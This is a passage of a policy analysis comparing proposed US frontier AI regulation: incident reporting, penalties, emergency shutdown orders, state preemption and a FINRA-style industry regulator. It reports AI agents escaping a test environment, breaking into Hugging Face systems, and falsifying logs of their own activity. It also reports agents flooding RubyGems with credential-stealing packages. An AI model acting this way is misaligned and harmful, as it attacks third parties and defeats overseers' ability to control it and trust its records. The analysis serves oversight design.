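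The developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A local police department could therefore hear about a dangerous model two days before the federal office that oversees it. The developer should send the same message to both.

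Members of the public could report incidents through the same confidential system. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review those from the public.

Developers could redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted material for five years and send the Under Secretary a full copy. The full copy would prevent developers from using redactions to hide bad results from the government.

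It would do less for the public, because a large part of any safety report describes risk-prevention mechanisms. Officials can ask for a formal review of an excessive redaction in a verifier's report, but the bill provides no such review for model reports. Alder could black out its whole biological assessment and cite public safety, and the Under Secretary would know the claim was unjustified but have no clear procedure for making Alder restore the text. Congress could fix this by applying the same review to both kinds of report.

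### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to LawAI, OpenAI disclosed this publicly and told the European Union's AI Office. It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office, because the EU's definition of a serious incident was written for AI products in use and may not cover a cyberattack that causes no physical damage.

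California's law would probably not have required a report either, because it treats loss of control as reportable only when it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would not require any injury, so its 72-hour reporting duty would probably apply. But the duty covers only models above the computing threshold, and public information does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible was above it. LawAI proposes that California tie the duty to the developer instead, so that an incident with any of the developer's general-purpose models would count, and Congress could do the same.

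The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline would have made little difference to how soon the public knew. OpenAI shut down part of its research system on July 20 after discovering that agents had compromised it. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members had unveiled a bill in response by July 23. A report under the Act would have been due the same day if OpenAI first had the facts on July 20.

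Detection took longer. The incident was under way by July 9, at least eleven days before the shutdown, and a deadline that starts when the developer knows the facts would not have shortened that period. LawAI recommends that California also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company cannot avoid reporting them by not looking for them. The federal bill requires a developer to describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, but sets no minimum standard for doing so.

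Developers may not report every incident voluntarily. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company might argue that its agents behaved badly but that this was not "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The regulations would need to define the term using events that anyone can recognize, such as a model getting around its developer's restrictions or attacking someone else's computers. They should probably cover near misses too.

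Congress was still seeking information long after the disclosure. Lawmakers sent OpenAI separate requests (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, but its chairman said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

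A mandatory report would have left some questions unanswered. The bill requires the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use and some related information. A developer could amend its report later, but the bill does not require it to do so or to submit a full investigation by a fixed date. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, and a second report after 30 days would be a good first addition.

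A fixed list of questions would also help officials separate the facts from the company's interpretation. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. If this is right, there is good reason to want reports whose contents the developer does not choose.

### The December discoveries in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and told the U.S. government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

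The companies were probably right to keep the details secret, since publishing them would help attackers before anyone could replace the weak systems. But the case exposes a gap in both federal plans. No model had escaped and no one had suffered harm, so the FRONTIER Act's incident rules would not have applied.

The discovery might have belonged in a developer's quarterly summary, because a model that can find cryptographic weaknesses could help someone build a cyber weapon. But a company that filed its summary on October 1 and made the discovery on October 2 could have waited until about January 1 to tell the Under Secretary. ARI's special filings would not have covered the discovery, because they concern the automation of AI research.

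ARI's safety frameworks are a better option, because each must specify when the developer will notify federal authorities of a risk. The federal minimum could require notice within 24 hours of a discovery that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. LawAI proposes a similar rule for California, which would give developers a day to update officials whenever a risk substantially exceeds the level they last reported.

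A central office would also see when different developers report similar discoveries, which neither company could easily learn alone. If two developers separately report the same kind of discovery within a few weeks, others may soon make it too, and the government has less time to respond than it would infer from either report alone.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Competitors could learn a lot about a developer's plans from how it divides computing power between projects. ARI proposes keeping the filings under security controls that match their sensitivity and exempting trade secrets from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts verifiers' reports from that law, but not incident reports or the quarterly summaries on internal use. Existing exemptions would protect many of these reports and summaries, though officials might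 have to defend each refusal to release one. Congress should decide which parts of these documents the public may request, so that developers know before they file.

Theft is harder to prevent than disclosure under a records law. An office holding the plans and weaknesses of every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill would limit access within the Under Secretary's office to people who need the information, but it would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and quarterly summaries. If 30 did, 31 offices would hold copies. If each office had an independent 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 27 percent.

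State officials need information to enforce the law, but not all of them need the description of an unrepaired weakness. The Under Secretary could send them a notice with the sensitive details removed and let them inspect the full report at a secure site. ARI's plan already partly limits who sees sensitive details, because developers would keep the detailed records and examiners would consult them only when a filing raised questions.

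Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals as one way to report sensitive measures, but these totals can still reveal information about competitors. If only two developers contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With five, each can still work out the average of the other four.

### Measures that developers could manipulate

Once a regulator tracks a measure, developers have a reason to improve their score on it, even if the work itself gets no better. Alder could raise its review rate by having staff approve outputs in seconds, or by breaking one large output into twenty trivial ones and reviewing those first. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

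One of their measures tests oversight directly by having an AI system try to subvert the research process in a controlled setting and counting how often the developer's safeguards catch it. Examiners could use a simpler version during a visit to Alder by planting 50 harmless errors at random among the AI outputs. If staff carefully review 20 percent of outputs, they should catch about ten errors. If they catch only one or two, most of the review is superficial.

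Examiners also can't assume that the logs are accurate. During the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents falsified the records of their own activity, according to LawAI. A developer relying on such records could file a wrong figure in good faith. ARI would require developers to keep records, but the regulations should also require them to store important records where the AI systems cannot change them.

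### How much the public should see

ARI would require public summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, because it considers the other categories more commercially sensitive. OpenAI would go further, at least in principle, by having the law require companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that can improve itself. IFP also recommends that developers share information about automation with the public, in addition to any disclosure Congress requires.

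OpenAI's willingness to publish weakens the case for keeping every overall figure secret, but it doesn't show that all of ARI's filings should be public. A company that publishes voluntarily can choose the figures that make it look capable or careful, and developers might answer a confidential questionnaire more frankly.

Congress could require each developer to publish a few of its figures in broad ranges after a three-month delay. Alder would then disclose that between 50 and 60 percent of its research computing went to autonomous work and that people reviewed less than 10 percent of the outputs. Competitors would learn little about its current projects, but outside researchers could see the trend and ask why people were reviewing so little of the work.

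The public would also need some information about incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president an anonymized yearly incident report, starting by January 2028, but would not have to publish it. A short public notice after each serious incident, issued once the immediate danger had passed, would be more useful. For discoveries too dangerous to describe, officials could at least confirm that they had checked the developer's account. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency did this in December 2026, when it confirmed that a discovery about cryptography in current use was new and valid without revealing how it worked.

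## Penalties, corrective orders and emergency powers

A developer can report a failure on time and then do nothing about it. If it is free to ignore an examiner's findings, the examiner can only advise it. The best test of who is in charge under each plan is therefore who can make the developer act.

Under ARI's blueprint, only the government could impose binding consequences, even after private verifiers took over most of the compliance work. The FRONTIER Act also gives verifiers no power to punish, but it divides that power among several officials. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive the reports, but could not fine a developer. Only a court could do that, after the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general sued. The Secretary of Commerce would hold a separate emergency power.

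### From a bad finding to a binding result

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, promises in its safety framework that a person will review every conversation its filters flag for biological risk, but the reviews stopped 40 days ago. Suppose also that the framework allows testers to extract dangerous instructions in up to 1 of every 200 attempts, when the limit should be 1 in 2,000.

| | The broken promise | The weak limit |
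|---|---|---|
| Who finds it under ARI's plan? | A federal examiner or, later, an accredited verifier | A federal examiner |
| Who makes the result binding? | The regulator | The regulator, if the limit falls short of the federal minimum |
| Who finds it under the FRONTIER Act? | The yearly compliance auditor | The licensed verifier |
| Who makes the result binding? | A court, if an attorney general sues | Nobody, unless the Under Secretary writes rules requiring a correction or the danger justifies an emergency order |

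ARI gives no figures for its penalties and does not say whether the regulator would impose them itself or ask a court to. Constitutional limits on agency fines may settle that question.

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives is more specific. It requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so Alder would be breaking the law by missing the reviews. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so Alder could owe up to $40 million. A large developer that operates a model without a current registration would pay $10,000 a day.

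A penalty of $1 million a day may be too small to deter a rich company. If the model brings in $3 million a day, Alder could pay the full penalty and still have $2 million of that revenue left. The bill therefore also lets an attorney general ask for an injunction, a court order to comply, which would probably worry Alder more than the penalty.

The penalties for very large developers cover violations such as refusing a verifier access, but not destroying the assessment records that the developer must keep. An injunction would come too late once the records were gone.

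### State attorneys general as a second enforcer

A state attorney general who opts in to receive developers' reports could sue for the same federal penalties. The state could then act even if the U.S. Attorney General declined to, perhaps because the administration liked the company.

This protection is limited. The state must normally notify the Attorney General before suing, and the Attorney General can join the case or halt it by suing separately over the same violations. The state's case resumes only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding resolution. Suppose California sues Alder for $40 million, and the Attorney General then files a similar suit and settles it for $1 million. A binding settlement would probably end California's claim. Congress could guard against this by letting the state object before a judge approves the settlement.

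### When a recommendation becomes a duty

Bullock identified a gap in the June discussion draft's penalties. Officials could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or provide records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. He thought regulations might fill the gap but doubted that courts would accept them without a clearer basis in the statute.

The July text added deadlines for responding to a verifier, but it still doesn't require Alder to follow the verifier's recommendations or specify a consequence if Alder replies that it will do nothing. Openly refusing might even be safer for Alder than agreeing to a tighter limit it doesn't intend to adopt, because a false promise risks a penalty for misrepresentation.

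The recommendation would become binding if Alder wrote it into its framework, because Alder must follow that document. But Alder could later remove it if it published a justification within 30 days. A developer that fears penalties therefore has a reason to promise little in its framework, and a verifier cannot require it to add commitments.

The regulations that the Under Secretary must write on mandatory corrections may not settle this, because the bill's penalties apply to violations of particular parts of the statute, and breaking one of those regulations isn't clearly among them. Similarly, the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes frameworks as having to conform to the minimum requirements, but the section that sets the framework duty and its penalty doesn't include those requirements or refer to them. A court might well read that section together with the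 one containing the requirements, but adding a few words to the bill would avoid a lawsuit over the question.

Trahan's November revision would use corrective orders to close the main gap. If Alder offered a limit of 1 in 500 and its verifier rejected that limit, an order could require 1 in 2,000 by a fixed date. The verifier would still only advise, and a public official would have to decide whether to act. The revision would bring the bill much closer to ARI's plan.

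The full text, when it appears, should give each corrective order a deadline, a daily penalty for ignoring it and a quick appeal. The government should also be able to issue an order on its own evidence, since a lenient verifier may never recommend a needed correction.

ARI's rule that work halts during a dispute over a safeguard would go further than a corrective order, which would leave the model in use until the dispute was settled. Leaving it in use seems reasonable for most faults but not for the most dangerous ones. Halting work gives Alder a strong reason to settle quickly, but it also gives a lot of power to an examiner with a weak objection.

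### Two kinds of emergency order

ARI expects emergency orders to be rare, since every safety framework would have to state when the developer must stop. A senior official named in the statute could halt development, internal use or release to address dangers that the frameworks and standards miss. The official could also order specific safeguards or recall a model already in service.

The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period, whose length ARI leaves to the drafters. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and that ruling could be appealed.

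The FRONTIER Act keeps the decision inside the Commerce Department for longer. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Alder would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding with reasons.

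| | ARI blueprint | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order? | A senior official named in the statute | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Under Secretary |
| What must the danger be? | Present or imminent severe harm | A present or impending catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it |
| How long does it last? | 72 hours, then while a court considers an extension, up to a fixed limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable on a new finding |
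| Who has to go to court? | The government | The developer |
| When can a court first review it? | Within days | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |

The bill has useful detail that ARI's outline lacks. Each order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once Alder meets those conditions or the danger passes. Alder could apply to have the order lifted at any time and get an answer within 14 days. An order would also cover altered copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Alder couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model.

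Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who did so willfully could also go to prison for up to ten years.

### A dangerous finding on a Friday

Suppose both systems are fully working by 2030. On the afternoon of Friday, March 1, a verifier finds that Alder's newest model, already on sale, will write working code to sabotage water-treatment plants. The verifier alerts the government within the hour, although the bill would give verifiers up to 72 hours to refer the matter.

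| Date | Under ARI's plan | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, March 1, 8 p.m. | A senior official orders Alder to withdraw the model. | The Secretary serves a provisional order without notice. |
| Monday, March 4 | The order lapses at 8 p.m. unless the government has gone to court. It files at noon. | Congress must have a copy of the order by today. |
| Monday, March 11 | The court is considering the evidence. | Alder requests a hearing on the last day allowed. |
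| Thursday, March 14 | The court upholds the order. Alder may appeal. | The order remains in force without court review. |
| Wednesday, April 10 | | The Secretary's deadline to hold the hearing and decide. |
| Friday, April 12 | | The Secretary issues a final order, and Alder can now sue. |
| Thursday, July 11 | | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it. |

The 72 hours under ARI's plan include only one working day. Government lawyers would have to spend the weekend turning a technical finding into evidence a judge could use, so the statute should require a judge with the right security clearance to be on call.

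Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder would wait 42 days for court review and lose $126 million in sales in that time, at $3 million a day. It would get an earlier hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision.

If the Secretary let the provisional order expire after 45 days without issuing a final one, no court could decide whether the facts had justified it. Alder could bring only a constitutional claim. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days is nearly four times as long as the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

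ARI's plan has the opposite risk. If Congress set the fixed period at 14 days and the judge needed 15 to decide, Alder could resume selling the model while it was still dangerous. The FRONTIER Act avoids this because a final order would stay in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspended it.

The difference between the two legal tests matters less than the timing. Under the bill, a court could overturn a final order that was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful, while ARI would require substantial evidence to support the order. Judges often treat these tests as much the same when they review an agency's factual findings.

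Congress could combine the plans by keeping the bill's rules on giving reasons for an order and rescinding it, but requiring the Secretary to go to court within ten days. Alder would then get an independent decision much sooner. The order would stay in force until the judge ruled, so a delay in court would not lift it from a dangerous model.

### Triggers, exclusive powers and the off switch

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes emergency proposals for assuming that someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe, without specifying what evidence is enough. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging such risks before making the finding that supports a final order. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who wants more discretion has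 a reason not to. The bill should set a deadline for publishing them.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction based substantially on such a risk. This would discourage a repeat of June, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's models. Officials could still use other laws to respond to a lesser danger or for another reason, such as keeping a technology from foreigners.

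The AI Kill Switch Act would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill after OpenAI's July incident. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists ARI among the bill's supporters.

The department could slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat. Failing to obey a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Companies would also have to maintain the technical means to carry out such orders, a requirement that neither ARI's blueprint nor the FRONTIER Act spells out. This requirement is useful because a developer can't fully stop a model if it can't find every running copy. The bill generally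 covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from the systems, so it wouldn't apply to Birch, the hypothetical laboratory with almost no revenue.

If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act would block Homeland Security's orders against imminent catastrophic risks unless the other law expressly referred to its emergency section.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. This standard could cover harms well short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The sponsors also promise due process. None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

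### What the states could still do

A federal statute could preempt (displace) the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, or leave them in force. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is about these state laws.

ARI would count compliance with federal law as compliance with a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, Alder's federal report would satisfy California's 15-day rule and New York's 72-hour rule. If Illinois shortened its deadline to 24 hours, Alder would have to meet that deadline separately.

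Other duties are harder to compare than deadlines. Illinois requires an independent audit, while ARI would begin with federal examiners. Alder would argue that a government examination protects the public at least as well as an independent audit, and Illinois might disagree. ARI's blueprint does not specify who would decide. The federal regulator could publish a list of state duties that are equivalent to federal ones, and a state could challenge that list in court.

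The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

This is narrower than the June draft, which would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock had argued that replacing state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal versions would be a reasonable compromise, but that the draft went much further. According to Capitol Releases, he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, also endorsed it.

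The narrower text still leaves several problems:

- The draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but the July text has no expiry date.
- The word "new" could mean that states may keep their existing laws. The sponsors' summary points the other way, since it names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets.
- The bill sets no later start date for preemption. If it became law on March 1, 2027, it could displace California's framework duty immediately, while the federal one would not begin for a year.
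- Preemption covers every developer of an AI model, including those too small for the federal duties. If a company trained a dangerous model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, neither level of government could make it publish a framework.

The three areas also leave out safety standards. California might be able to require that a biological filter fail no more than once in 2,000 attempts, but not an outside audit to check it. A court might still find that such a standard conflicted with the federal system. The question could soon matter. Bureau of AI reports that California's November recommendations called for the state to set baseline standards.

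The sponsors want uniform rules to avoid differing state regulations, according to the bill summary that Ripon Advance reported. Developers release the same model across the country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for everyone. Bullock also notes that states have far less capacity for complex regulation, which is another reason to favor a national rule.

This is a good reason to build a strong federal regulator, but a weaker reason to stop states from doing more. State laws are a safeguard if the federal regulator turns out to be lax. They also give Congress something to copy, and Bullock notes that the draft took some transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law. Uniformity probably matters most for forms and definitions, since requiring several versions of the same incident report doesn't make anyone safer.

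Opinion is moving toward a federal minimum that states may exceed. ARI and its allies asked the Senate for one in September, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their plan "a floor – not a ceiling", and Trahan's November revision also moves toward one. Obernolte, who had long sought to preempt state AI laws, accepted the July compromise, but Trahan released the revision on her own. A bill that gave states more freedom might lose the Republican support that made the July version possible.

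### An expiry date for the regulator

ARI would end its whole system nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, so a regulator that had become too harsh, too close to the industry or useless would not continue by default. In the later years, separate reviews would examine how well each function worked, and the Government Accountability Office would also review every function before the nine years were up.

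Congress can also let a useful law lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about attacks, expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only temporarily.

If ARI's plan became law on March 1, 2027, it could also lapse on March 1, 2036. Examiners might start leaving a year earlier, and a developer facing an expensive new standard might try to delay until the law ended. State laws would reduce the effect of a lapse, because ARI would leave them in force and Alder would have to comply with them directly again. But federal examinations and emergency powers would end immediately.

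Congress could reduce the danger by having the three functions expire in different years, or by having the law renew automatically for one year if neither chamber had voted on renewal. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. It would require several periodic reviews and reports, including a report to Congress twice a year on emergency orders, but it would not force Congress to decide whether the whole system was working.

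## How much authority a private body may hold: the FINRA model and constitutional limits

Under both ARI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act, only a public official or a court could make a developer act. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving more power to a private body funded mostly by AI developers. That body would write and run the tests, and eventually decide whether a company could release a model in the United States.

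### The Hassabis plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Hassabis called for a standards body under federal oversight. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates U.S. brokerage firms. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis wants industry funding so that the body can hire top researchers and afford large-scale testing.

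At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter. It would initially consult developers on them but later write its own and keep them secret so that no company could train a model to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

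The body would even decide which models to cover, because a model would count as "frontier" if it scored high enough on benchmarks that the body chose. An advantage over counting arithmetic operations is that a dangerous model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which the FRONTIER Act could not reach, would be covered if it scored high enough.

| Decision | ARI blueprint | FRONTIER Act, July text | Hassabis plan, compulsory stage |
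|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Congress, then the regulator | Congress, then the Under Secretary | The standards body |
| What counts as good enough? | The regulator | The Under Secretary in part, and licensed verifiers | The standards body |
| Who does the outside testing? | Federal examiners, with verifiers later | Licensed verifiers | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
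| Who can stop a release? | A senior official, with quick court review | The Secretary of Commerce | The standards body, by failing the model |

### How FINRA makes and enforces rules

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It licenses securities professionals and watches the markets for manipulation. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA and agree to follow its rules.

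Suppose FINRA wants brokers to record certain phone calls:

1. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets.
2. The SEC invites public comment and approves the rule if it is consistent with securities law.
3. FINRA's examiners visit a firm and find no recordings. FINRA's staff file a complaint, and a FINRA hearing panel fines the firm.
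4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC can also add or delete FINRA rules whenever it thinks this necessary. Judge Duncan (2026) listed the SEC's other powers over FINRA in the horse-racing case *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The SEC can investigate a broker itself, enforce a rule in FINRA's place, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw FINRA's authority altogether.

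FINRA therefore does most of the daily work, but a federal agency can reverse nearly all of it. Hassabis's plan does not specify whether a federal official could rewrite one of the new body's tests or overrule a failing grade, though the plan's safety and legality both depend heavily on this.

### Support from the industry and the administration

Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration and other AI executives before he published the plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the idea.

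The same week, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. A new AI regulator would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or how closely the SEC would supervise it.

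A body with known tests and a 30-day review appeals to developers because it would be more predictable than the government's interventions in June, and because the industry would help design it.

As of early December 2026, no decision on the Treasury plan is publicly known, and no such body is known to be operating. Hassabis will probably miss his target. Developers could start the voluntary stage without Congress, since they can agree to show their models to anyone. The compulsory stage would almost certainly need a statute, because the SEC's existing powers concern securities, not the safety of AI models.

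### A regulator with five paying members

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) respond to the plan in detail in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They call a FINRA-style body a reasonable choice but think its success depends on details that nobody has settled. They compare industry funding to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by having more public members than industry members on its board, but that may not be enough, since public members can acquire conflicts over time.

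The small number of AI developers makes this problem worse. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one without much trouble. Suppose the AI body costs $100 million a year and five developers share the cost equally. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, leaves the voluntary stage after a bad result, the other four must each pay $25 million instead of $20 million, or the body must shrink by a fifth. The staff writing Alder's report would know that a bad result could have this effect.

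Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, while developers would fund shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, which has long experience with classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

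FINRA also offers little guidance on secrecy because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, none of its examinations has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI tester could easily produce such information, as the December discoveries in cryptography suggest. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results the public, the developer and officials with security clearances may each see.

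ARI rejects the self-regulating model outright and would deny verifiers even a governing body of their own. Under the Hassabis plan, the same people would write the tests, run them and decide who had passed, so they would have to admit their own mistake if a test was bad.

Still, Hassabis's proposal addresses the shortage of skilled examiners better than ARI's does. A private body would not be bound by the federal pay scale and could begin hiring as soon as developers funded it. Under ARI's plan, hiring would have to wait for Congress to pass a law and fund an office.

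### When a private decision needs a public one

The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and enforcement to the President. Neither can hand its power to a private group and give up control of it, a principle that judges call the private nondelegation doctrine. The cases suggest asking these questions in order:

1. Does the private party's decision bind anyone, or is it only advice or information?
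2. If it binds someone, can a public agency reject or change it?
3. Can the agency do so before the decision causes harm that a later reversal could not repair?

The Supreme Court worked out the main rule in two cases about coal. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on maximum working hours that also applied to other producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck this down as "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let some companies regulate their competitors. Congress then rewrote the law so that producers could propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

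An agency must also use its power to decide. *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004) arose after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let state commissions make certain decisions about competitors' access to telephone networks. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that an agency may ask outsiders for facts and advice but may not let them make its decisions unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The court also said an agency may not simply approve whatever outsiders send it. The outsiders in that case were state governments, but the court applied the same limit on handing over decisions to private parties.

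The Supreme Court confirmed the basic rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company helped run a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and its financial projections affected how much telecom companies had to pay into it. The Court allowed this because the company made no policy, followed the FCC's rules and needed the agency's approval before its projections took effect.

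In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not use a fast internal process to expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. Winning an appeal would have done little for a firm that had already closed. The court let FINRA keep its ordinary role and left larger questions about its powers for later.

### Two appeals courts disagree about horse racing

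In 2020, Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power over doping and racetrack safety, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its supervisor. Congress modeled the law on the one behind FINRA but gave the supervisor less power over rules. The FTC could reject a proposed rule for conflicting with the statute, but not for being bad policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the authority's rules, and the courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

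They still disagree about enforcement. The authority can investigate people, demand records, impose fines and go to court. The FTC can review a fine only after the authority imposes it, although the FTC or an administrative judge can suspend the penalty in the meantime. In one case Duncan describes, a veterinarian left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the authority imposed a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

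The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the enforcement system in December 2025. The court reasoned in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al.* (2025) that the FTC can use its power over the rules to control enforcement, for example by requiring its permission before each lawsuit. The challengers had attacked the whole system, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The court said it would consider a particular abuse if someone challenged one.

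In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit again reached the opposite result. Duncan wrote for the court that Congress had given enforcement to the private authority and that the FTC could not change that by making a rule. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets. The enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law even if the mayor could cancel a ticket later.

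The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again when Duncan wrote. In a July 2026 analysis, *Off to the Races*, the law firm FBT Gibbons expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court, but the Court is not known to have agreed to hear it.

Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring, in the AI statute itself, that an official approve each enforcement step. That system should survive under either court's reasoning. If the statute only lets the agency add the requirement later, a developer based in Texas could sue there and would have a good chance of winning.

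### Who can dismiss the regulator

If an official must make the final decision, the President's power over that official matters a great deal. The Supreme Court considered a similar chain of command in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). The SEC appoints the members of the PCAOB, the board that inspects audit firms, but at the time could dismiss them only for good cause. The Court assumed that the President, in turn, could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. It held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control, so it struck down the board members' protection but allowed the board to keep operating.

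On June 29, 2026, the Court went much further in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose after President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners without giving any of the reasons the statute required. The Court held that the Constitution does not let Congress limit the president's reasons for dismissing FTC commissioners, because the FTC makes binding rules, enforces them and sues on behalf of the government. The 6–3 decision overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected independent commissions.

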